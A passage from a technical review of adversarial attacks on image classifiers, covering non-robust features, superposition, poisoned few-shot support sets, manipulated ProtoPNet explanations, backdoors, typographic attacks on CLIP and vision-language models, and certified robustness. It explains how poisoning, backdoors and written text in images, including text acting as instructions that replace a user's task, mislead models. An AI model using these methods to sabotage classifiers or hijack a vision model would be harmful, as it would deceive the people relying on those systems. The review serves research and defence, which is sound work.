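Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned a good deal from images that look mislabelled to people. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in its nine groups are breeds of dog. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a network that always output "dog" would score about 58%.

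In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. They started from randomly chosen images and adjusted each one until its internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. They gave the adjusted images the labels of the matching training images and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. This network scored 85.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% under attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% under attack for ordinary training on the original images. The data alone can therefore provide some robustness, though much less than the 70.9% from adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a larger gap under an L∞ budget of 8/255, with 2.0% for training on filtered images and 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust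 features that the filtering left behind.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

One objection is that the altered images might also contain faint robust features. An attack towards "cat" could add a little visible cat shape, which a new network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier limited to those features was trained on the altered images with random target labels and scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so some leakage had occurred. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but in Ilyas and colleagues' table that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. When the altered images were instead labelled with the next category, the same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% total for that version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

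Eric Wallace suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network might be copying the old one, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. It may be copying features, but that would fit their claim, since copied features would not help with clean photographs unless they were useful there.

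A more serious challenge comes from adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one network f while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target category and y the true one. If a perturbation changed a feature that all the networks use, it would raise the second term. The search therefore favours weaknesses that only f has. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with the next category as the target. The table shows the results for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

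| Attack | Fools the network it targets | Gets the same wrong label from a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The new network's clean accuracy was 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learned from the visible content. Its training pictures of dogs carried the next category's label, so it gave clean pictures of dogs that label too.

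Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data have no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with pixel values around −1 and 1 and 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, a ResNet18 was robust as well. But once it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction for almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier likewise became vulnerable when it fitted a few meaningless training images. Overfitting can therefore bring a boundary close to the data in both linear classifiers and deep networks.

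Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, use real features, and that fixing a network's bugs would not remove those. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since the perturbations that networks learned nothing from also failed to fool other networks. In the original study, transferred perturbations more often fooled the network designs that learned more from the relabelled images.

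Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They gave the original and altered versions of an image to four networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They then compared the change in those networks' average output with the usual difference between clean images of the two categories. A ratio near 1 means the change of category also appears in the other networks' output, and a ratio near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while most successful attacks with larger budgets used features.

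Under this measure, transfer is a sign of real features, so a flaw shared by all five networks would count as a feature. A separate check supports the distinction. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images altered by each method. The network had seen the same kinds of change in training, so it should recognise a real feature despite them. Of the images altered by ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept the target label. Of those altered by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

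### Features that share too few dimensions

Non-robust features explain what an attack changes in the image, but not how the network represents it. Another explanation begins with superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction fᵢ in the space of a layer's activations, and an input's activation as the sum of its active features. Reading off feature j then gives

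aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summing over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and each fᵢ has length 1. The sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but a space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that all the terms add up.

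If 100 feature directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.2 in absolute value. Changing each of the other 99 features by only 0.05 can therefore add 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, to the reading of feature j, which is as much as if feature j were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis tested this idea with a toy network of the same size, extending a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. It compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

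h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In this setting, researchers can control superposition through the data. When most features are usually absent, the network can store more of them because they seldom interfere. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on inputs ranging from dense to sparse and found that those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

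Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so the networks differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, so they would have underestimated the effect of superposition. They also acknowledge that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

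The evidence from real image classifiers is indirect because researchers have not manipulated superposition directly in a real network. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so, so they used sparse autoencoders to compare ResNet18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. It should be less accurate when many features overlap, and the autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks. In a separate test, images altered by PGD used an average of 351 dictionary entries in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for clean images.

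Superposition could produce both results, but so could other causes. Adversarial training may make a network's activations simpler and easier to rebuild, even if the features overlap as much as before. An altered image may also need more dictionary entries because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from ordinary activations and describes unusual ones inefficiently.

In the toy-model preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi uses the same network of 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplies 30 features by 6.0 and labels them robust, and multiplies the other 70 by 0.2 and labels them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that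 adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack budget, which was 10% of the average length of an input. The strong features account for nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, the budget was at least 1 and no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attack could outweigh any of them. The network also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is weak, not that it predicts a label. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

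### What the explanations imply about prototypes

If overfitting tilts the boundary, the class means may still be good summaries of their categories, but the classifier's rule doesn't compare inputs with them properly. Tanay and Griffin treat the nearest-mean rule in pixel space as the linear classifier with the weakest adversarial examples, though it can still have some and is often less accurate. The high-dimensional argument applies to any classifier that makes errors, including one that stores individual exemplars, so it is not specific to prototypes.

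Non-robust features seem to imply that the class mean contains the wrong features, at least from a person's point of view. A network's "cat" mean would record faint textures as well as ears. But Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model with two normally distributed classes, in which robust training learns exactly the same means as ordinary training. Only the variances that the classifier assigns to the features change. If the features vary independently and s² is the true variance of one of them, robust training replaces it with

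s²/2 + 1/λ + √( s²/λ + s⁴/4 )

where λ tends to fall as the attack budget grows. In the example with means at (1, 0.003) and (−1, −0.003), setting 1/λ to 0.01 raises the second feature's variance from 0.000001 to about 0.01. The classifier then almost ignores that feature, and its boundary moves back to about 1 unit from the dog mean. The error rate rises to 0.04% again, which is the price of giving up a useful feature. In this model, the prototype stays the same and the measure of distance from it changes. A deep network can also change which features it computes, so its class means in feature space may change as well.

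With superposition, by contrast, a class mean could be made entirely of features that a person would accept, but the network couldn't keep features apart, so a combination of irrelevant ones would register as ears and whiskers. Neural collapse doesn't rule this out, because it separates only the K class means, and the many features that earlier layers use to reach them can still overlap.

### Which explanations can be true together

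Most of these explanations are compatible. Tilting and non-robust features can even involve the same geometry, a boundary that depends on a direction in which the data vary very little. The two explanations disagree about whether the categories really differ in that direction. The relabelling experiment shows that categories often do, although Nakkiran's examples show that adversarial examples can exist even when they don't. The evidence shows that neither overfitting alone nor useful features alone accounts for every adversarial example.

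The non-robust features explanation is harder to separate from superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain Ilyas and colleagues' main result, that relabelled images can teach a new network, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Adversarial training can't show which explanation is right, because it may both remove non-robust features and reduce the overlap between features.

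A better experiment would vary the two causes separately. Researchers could generate artificial images from a known set of patterns, some of them fragile (easy to disturb), and train networks with different numbers of dimensions on those images. They would have to check that the wider networks represent the same patterns as the narrow ones but with less overlap, since a network might use extra dimensions to learn something new. If fragile patterns are the main cause, removing them from the images should make even a narrow network robust, and widening a network that still uses them should help little. If superposition is the main cause, a narrow network should remain vulnerable even without fragile patterns, and widening it should protect it.

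## Attacks on the prototypes and on the similarity judgement

The attacks described so far change the picture that a classifier labels. But the label also depends on the prototypes the classifier compares the picture with, and on how it measures similarity. Some classifiers also show the user a reason for each label, such as a matching part of a training photograph. An attacker can interfere with any of these, and can make the reason meaningless while the label stays correct.

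### Altering the examples behind a prototype

Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced prototypical networks in 2017 for tasks that provide only a few labelled examples of each category. A developer trains the network on many small classification tasks. A user can then add new categories by supplying, say, five photographs of each, which together form the support set. The network computes a feature vector for each photograph and averages the vectors in each category:

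mₖ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ), summing over the n support examples of category k

pₖ = exp(−‖h(x) − mₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖h(x) − mⱼ‖²)

A new picture x, called a query, gets the label of the nearest mean. The network needs no further training, but an average of so few vectors is easy to shift. If one of n vectors moves by some distance, the mean moves by that distance divided by n.

In the earlier example, the dog mean is at 1 on the first feature, the cat mean is at −1, and the boundary is at 0. Suppose each mean comes from five support photographs, and an attacker moves one dog photograph 10 units away from the cats on that feature. The dog mean then moves from 1 to 3, and the boundary from 0 to 1. The boundary now passes through the old centre of the dogs, so the classifier labels half of all dogs "cat", up from 16%. The altered photograph is on the dog side of the original boundary, so comparing its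 label with the original classifier's prediction would not expose it. With 50 photographs per category, the same change would move the boundary by only 0.1.

Moving one dog's features towards the cats can do even more damage. A shift of 12 units moves the dog mean to −1.4, past the cat mean. Nearly all dogs are then closer to the cat mean than to their own. The classifier labels only about 30% of animals correctly, which is worse than guessing.

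Changes that are hard to see can shift a photograph's features this far. Sabour and colleagues used such changes to move an image's features most of the way to those of an unrelated image. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) measured how much damage altered support examples can do. Most of their tests used Simple CNAPs, a classifier whose last stage is a prototypical network. Simple CNAPs also uses the support examples to rescale and shift its features, so altered examples can distort both the class means and the space in which it makes comparisons.

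The researchers used PGD to find changes to the support images that raise the loss on a set of queries:

maximise over δ the average loss on the queries, given support images x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

They altered a fifth of the support images in each category, changing each pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range and leaving all the labels correct. They then tested the classifier on queries not used to compute the changes. For comparison, they made ordinary adversarial images, each designed only to be misclassified itself, and put those into the support set with their correct labels.

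| Pictures | Clean support set | Jointly altered examples | Ordinary adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| Quick sketches | 74.1% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

The jointly altered examples reduced accuracy far more, because the attack accounts for how the classifier combines them. Accuracy on drawings and digits fell least. Unlike an ordinary adversarial image, which causes one error, these support sets caused errors on pictures the attacker had never seen.

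The attacker needs the classifier's weights, a way to replace some of the support examples, and enough labelled images to use as queries. The weights are the hardest requirement to avoid, because the attack transfers poorly. On CIFAR-100, Oldewage and colleagues altered half of the support set and allowed changes of up to 30% of the brightness range, about ten times the usual budget. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the network used to compute the changes, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a similar network with separately trained features. Ordinary adversarial images transferred about as well. The researchers conclude that poor transfer prevents the attack from being used in practice, but it would not protect a service built on a feature network that anyone can download.

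Other attacks have narrower aims. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) considers an attacker who alters the support examples of a single category so that the classifier assigns genuine members of that category to other categories. The altered examples still look like members of the category, and the classifier still groups them together. *FCert* (2024) describes a feature collision attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which gives a correctly labelled support example nearly the same features as one chosen test picture. If a category has only one support example, its prototype then almost coincides with that test picture, but with five examples the prototype moves only a fifth of the way there.

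In all these cases, the attacker must be able to supply examples. This is plausible when a service collects examples from the public, but much less so when a hospital or factory uses its own photographs. *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* reports that a version of adversarial training significantly improves resistance to both altered support examples and altered queries.

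### Classifying by resemblance to stored parts

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, stores prototypes of parts, such as a beak or a wing, instead of one prototype for a whole category. A common test uses photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. ProtoPNet then compares every vector z in the grid with every prototype p:

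s(z, p) = log [ (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + η) ]

Here η is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If η is 0.0001, identical vectors score 9.2, vectors 0.02 apart score 3.9, and vectors 1 apart score 0.7. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps the highest score anywhere in the grid. The last layer multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up to get each species' logit.

Late in training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a patch of a real photograph. ProtoPNet can then explain a label by displaying that patch next to the matching part of the new photograph. Its developers describe this as similar to how people explain such judgements.

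### When the displayed resemblance means nothing

The explanation is useful only if people and the network find the same patches similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network can find patches similar when people do not, and vice versa.

In their first experiment, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet had labelled correctly and chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then used PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 to raise the prototype's similarity to another region and lower its similarity to the original one. In their examples, ProtoPNet still named the right species, but it now matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

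They repeated the attack on 200 photographs for each of two networks and counted it as successful if at least one of the five best-matching prototypes moved to a different region. This criterion is lenient, since the other four matches might still have made sense. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 inside ProtoPNet and on 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

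The attacker needs the network's gradients and control over the digital image. Few attackers would have a reason to change only the explanation, unless someone checks it before trusting the label, as a doctor might.

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species with JPEG, a common image format that discards fine detail, before training ProtoPNet. Compressed and uncompressed photographs look nearly the same to people. But when the researchers gave ProtoPNet the uncompressed version of a test photograph, the photograph's similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply, and other prototypes often ranked highest.

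ProtoPNet's accuracy with ResNet-18 on the whole test set fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when the researchers tested it on only uncompressed photographs. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire drop came from the species whose training photographs had been compressed, and accuracy on those must have fallen by about 71 points. ProtoPNet had learned to recognise these species largely by traces of compression, although its explanations displayed beaks and wings.

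This could easily happen by accident. If a hospital's pictures of one disease all came from the same scanner, a network could learn the scanner's noise while its explanation still showed a plausible patch of tissue. Compressing random images during training made the similarities much more stable but did not fully solve the problem, and it helps only if the developer already suspects compression. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on their own judgement of what looks similar to people, but the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on that judgement.

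### Explanations that leave out part of the decision

A displayed match can also mislead people without noise or tampering. Each vector in ProtoPNet's grid can depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the region it stands for. According to *This actually looks like that* (2024), this makes the highlighted regions imprecise, and most designs derived from ProtoPNet probably have the same problem. The paper proposes replacing ProtoPNet with Proto-BagNets, which uses a network that examines small patches separately, so the highlighted region more closely matches what the network used.

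An explanation that shows only the best matches leaves out the other matches that contribute to the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier for emperor and royal penguins, in which the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8. Suppose this match adds 8 to the logit for "royal", while two weaker matches each add 5 to the logit for "emperor". The label is then "emperor", by 10 to 8, despite the strongest match. The paper proposes explanations that are formally guaranteed to include enough information about the prototypes to justify the label.

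Even a prototype's picture may not match its role in the decision. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) studied a related design, in which a second network, the decoder, draws each prototype as an image. The researchers trained a classifier that separated handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.8% accuracy. One of its four prototypes looked like a clear zero, and its twelve nearest test images were all zeros. But when the researchers converted the last layer's weights into probabilities, this prototype counted 66% towards "other digits". The classifier still labelled those twelve zeros correctly, so the rest of the network must have outweighed the misleading prototype.

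Another test fixed the prototypes at random values and trained only the rest of the network. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the decoder still drew sharp digits. The drawings therefore don't show that the prototypes had learned anything about digits. The experiments used only simple handwritten digits, but they give a reason to check the last layer's weights before trusting a picture of a prototype.

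An attacker with full control of a network could replace its stored prototypes. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers an attacker who retrains a finished network so that its prototypes match patches from images the attacker chose, which makes the explanations uninformative. The paper also examines backdoor attacks, in which an attacker interferes with training so that the network later misbehaves on inputs containing a chosen signal. Outsiders rarely have this much access, but a dishonest supplier might, and a buyer who checked only accuracy could miss the change.

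*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a newer part-prototype model on images of ballots, with attackers who could not see its parameters. Judged by accuracy alone, the model was as vulnerable as ordinary classifiers. Some researchers have hoped that part prototypes would make ordinary attacks harder, since an attacker would have to falsify the explanation as well as the label. Someone who read the explanations might still notice that they made no sense, but this would be little help in a system that counts thousands of ballots automatically.

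### Images that outscore every real member

An attacker who doesn't need to start from a real photograph can search for any image with a very high score. In *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used this approach to make fooling images, the meaningless pictures mentioned earlier. One of their methods was evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a set of images and keeps the changes that raise the score.

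Such an image can score higher than every real member of its category. In the two-mean example, the log-odds of "dog" are 2x, where x is the first feature. Among 1,000 dogs, the highest x is typically about 4.2, which gives log-odds of about 8.5. An input at x = 10 has log-odds of 20, although it is nine standard deviations from the dog mean. Because the score keeps rising with x, a search guided only by the score can continue past the range of real dogs.

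The same kind of search therefore produces both a fooling image and a category's preferred input. Without enough restrictions, such as a penalty on large pixel values, the search may find a texture or repeated pattern that raises the score as much as a whole animal would. The result shows which features raise the score, but it doesn't show what the classifier would treat as an average dog, or that it represents dogs as meaningless patterns.

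Scoring by distance removes part of the problem. If the score is −‖h(x) − μₖ‖², no input can score higher than one whose features are exactly at the class mean, and in ProtoPNet no patch can match a prototype better than one with an identical feature vector. But very different images can have nearly the same features, so a search could still find a meaningless image whose features lie close to the mean for dogs, and it would score higher than almost any real picture of a dog. Typicality scores based on distance therefore need a separate check that the input is an ordinary picture.

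Evolutionary search needs only the classifier's scores, so an attacker could run it against an online service that reports them, although it may take many attempts. Gradient search also needs the weights. With either method, the attacker must be able to submit any image, and a person who saw a fooling image would immediately notice something odd, so these attacks are most plausible where nobody looks at the images. Training on noise, as Hein and colleagues did, can lower a network's confidence on some fooling images.

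### Written words that override the object

CLIP, which labels a picture with the nearest caption, learned to read some of the writing that often appears in its training images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines what individual units in CLIP's image network respond to. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, and another that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

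This allows what the researchers call a typographic attack. When they added dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle, CLIP labelled the dog "piggy bank". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP also labelled an apple "iPod" when the picture included a handwritten note with that word, and a dog "pizza" when the picture contained the word "pizza". The change is large and people can read it, so a typographic attack is not an adversarial perturbation in the narrow sense. People understand that the note is a separate object, whereas CLIP compares the whole picture with each caption.

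A simplified model shows how the word can win. Suppose the image vector is a mixture of two caption vectors of length 1:

v = a · t_apple + b · t_iPod

where a is the strength of the visible apple and b the strength of the written word. If c is the similarity t_apple · t_iPod, the difference between the two scores is

v · t_apple − v · t_iPod = (a − b)(1 − c)

The label switches to "iPod" as soon as b exceeds a, even though the apple still contributes to the vector. Part of the problem is therefore that the classifier can output only one of the two names. If the user adds the caption "an apple with a note that says iPod", and its vector lies midway between those for the two names, it will score highest when a and b are similar. With c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 1.2, the scores are 1.6 for "apple", 1.7 for "iPod" and about 1.9 for the longer caption. But users seldom know in advance which words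 will appear in a picture.

Research cited in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on stickers placed in front of household robots, has since located part of the mechanism in particular components of the later layers of CLIP's image network. These components pass information about written words to the vector that CLIP compares with the captions. The weakness appears in models of different sizes.

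Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word on it. They also made versions with the word covered. They tested 99 models that compare images with captions, as CLIP does, to see whether each image was closer to the object's name or to the written word. The written words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Larger notes lowered it more, but larger models of this kind were not noticeably less affected.

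Ten versions of one network, each trained on a different collection of images, scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with words. The version trained only on images that OpenAI's CLIP had judged similar to their captions scored 71%, compared with 89% for the version trained on the unfiltered collection. This kind of filtering may favour images that contain their own captions as text, and so pass CLIP's weakness on to new models.

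The researchers also tested vision-language models that answer in text, by asking them to choose between the object's name and the written word.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% |
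| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, but CLIP chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Both LLaVA models in the table use the image network of this same CLIP model, yet the larger one answered far more questions correctly. The image network's output must therefore still contain information about the object that the larger language model can use and the nearest-caption rule misses. Size alone doesn't guarantee a better score, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the larger LLaVA.

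The test may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because it offers the written word as one of only two answers. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the strongest models of 2024 and 2025 had largely overcome the simple version of the attack. They don't show how models released in 2026 perform, or how any model handles subtler text. *Not What You Asked For* describes an attack called SceneTAP, which places misleading words where they look natural in a scene, and reports that it fooled leading vision-language models in physical settings. Writing in a picture can also act as an instruction to a model that answers in text, and *QuISE* (2026) reviews attacks that use such writing to replace the user's task with another.

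Typographic attacks need less access than any of the others. The attacker needs only a pen, paper and a place in front of the camera, not a computer or the model's weights or scores. Because people can easily notice these attacks, they pose the greatest risk to systems that act on camera images without human review, especially those that still label objects by the nearest caption.

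## Classifiers built on prototypes and what they can guarantee

A classifier that labels an input by its nearest stored vector decides from a few distances, so one can calculate how far an input can move before its label changes. That calculation can rule out every attack within some budget, including attacks not yet invented. An input's certified radius is the distance within which its label provably cannot change. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius covers the budget. Accuracy under an attack such as PGD is weaker evidence, because a better attack might cause more errors.

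### Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, stores one or more labelled prototypes for each category. In the basic version, these are points in the input space, so a prototype for a handwritten digit is itself an image. During training, the program takes one example at a time and finds the nearest prototype. If that prototype has the same label as the example, the program moves it slightly towards the example, and otherwise moves it away. The prototypes end up where they separate the categories well, which need not be at the category means.

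Sato and Yamada's generalized version, from 1995, replaced this rule with a loss that gradient descent can reduce:

loss(x) = (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance from x to the nearest prototype of its own category, and d₋ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other category. The loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier labels x correctly.

### Half the gap between two distances

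The certificate follows from the triangle inequality. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, its distance to the nearest right prototype grows by at most r, to d₊ + r. Its distance to every wrong prototype shrinks by at most r, so none is closer than d₋ − r. The label can't change while d₊ + r is less than d₋ − r, which means that it is safe for any

r < (d₋ − d₊) / 2

The proof requires only that the classifier and the attacker's budget use the same measure of distance, and it works for L2, L∞ and many others. Once the classifier has computed its distances, calculating the guarantee takes one subtraction and one division.

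The two-mean example has prototypes at (1, 0) for dogs and (−1, 0) for cats. A dog at (0.6, 2) is 2.04 from the dog prototype and 2.56 from the cat prototype, so its certified radius is about 0.26. The boundary is the vertical line through 0, which is 0.6 away from the dog, so the bound is correct but covers less than half the true distance.

For two prototypes w₊ and w₋ and ordinary straight-line distance, the exact distance to the boundary is

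(d₋² − d₊²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖) = [ (d₋ − d₊)/2 ] · [ (d₋ + d₊) / ‖w₊ − w₋‖ ]

The second factor measures how loose the simple bound is. It is 1 for an input on the line between the prototypes, and 2.3 for the dog at (0.6, 2). It grows when an input differs from both prototypes in ways that don't help to tell them apart. This happens often with images. For example, a handwritten 4 can differ from every stored digit in slant and thickness.

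### Certified accuracy on digits and small photographs

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved the half-gap bound for a broad family of distances and applied it to generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). The table compares GLVQ with the strongest neural network listed in the paper for each setting.

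| Images and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | Neural network | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | GLVQ | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | Neural network | 98.9% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | GLVQ | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Neural network | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | GLVQ | 48.6% | 38.1% |
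| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | Neural network | about 82% | about 73% |

The networks did better in every row, but their certificates took far more computation. With the L2 budget, the networks had to process 100 noisy copies of each MNIST image and about 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 image. Each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, and GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time. GLVQ's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is a more basic problem. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, and GLVQ mislabels more than half of the images, so a guarantee is of little use.

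Part of the deficit on MNIST came from the bound rather than the classifier. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) calculated the exact distance to the boundary for classifiers that use L2 distance. With several prototypes per category, this requires solving a small optimisation problem, which took about half a second per image on MNIST. They also accounted for the limits on pixel values, which rule out some attacks. They then trained their own version, PNPC, to increase a tighter bound directly. An L2 budget of 1.58 can turn about two and a half pixels from black to white.

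| Classifier on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 1.58 | Certified at L2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, half-gap bound | 95.8% | 34.4% | not given |
| GLVQ, exact distance | 95.8% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| PNPC, exact distance | 97.3% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 47.3% | 23.7% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier, so its certified accuracy nearly doubled without retraining. For PNPC, the average radius was 0.39 under the half-gap bound and 1.99 when computed exactly. At a budget of 1.58, PNPC also beat the best network with a deterministic certificate, which reached 62.8%. Networks whose certificates rely on random noise remained ahead at some budgets. One had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at 1.5 but 0% at 2.

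The last row shows the simplest exemplar rule, which stores all the training images and copies the label of the nearest one. It is almost as accurate as PNPC on clean digits but much easier to attack, because a single odd training image can put a boundary close to ordinary digits. PNPC can place its 4,000 prototypes to keep boundaries away from them. On these digits, replacing the training images with prototypes helps, provided that training chooses the prototypes for robustness.

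### A guarantee in a perceptual metric

To get better results on photographs, Voráček and Hein replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed network, here AlexNet, rescales the features at several layers and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets of features. Researchers have found that it matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. A PNPC that compared CIFAR-10 images by LPIPS had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An adversarially trained network from an earlier study had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and an accuracy of only 9.8% under attack in the same metric.

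Voráček and Hein then attacked their classifier with ordinary pixel budgets. Its accuracy fell to 49% at an L∞ budget of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The certificate still holds, because it covers only images whose AlexNet features stay close to the original's. AlexNet is itself easy to attack, so a pixel change that people can't see may move its features a long way, as the successful attacks on certified images must have done. A certified accuracy of 40.5% in LPIPS can't be ranked against 20.4% in L∞, because the two certificates cover different sets of images and neither set contains the other.

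### Carrying a guarantee through a deep network

The same difficulty affects any classifier that puts prototypes on top of a deep feature extractor h. The half-gap bound then gives a radius ε in feature space, but the attacker changes pixels, and we have not yet bounded how far a small change in pixels can move h(x).

A Lipschitz constant supplies the limit. If h never stretches the distance from x to another image by more than a factor of L, then

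‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every image y

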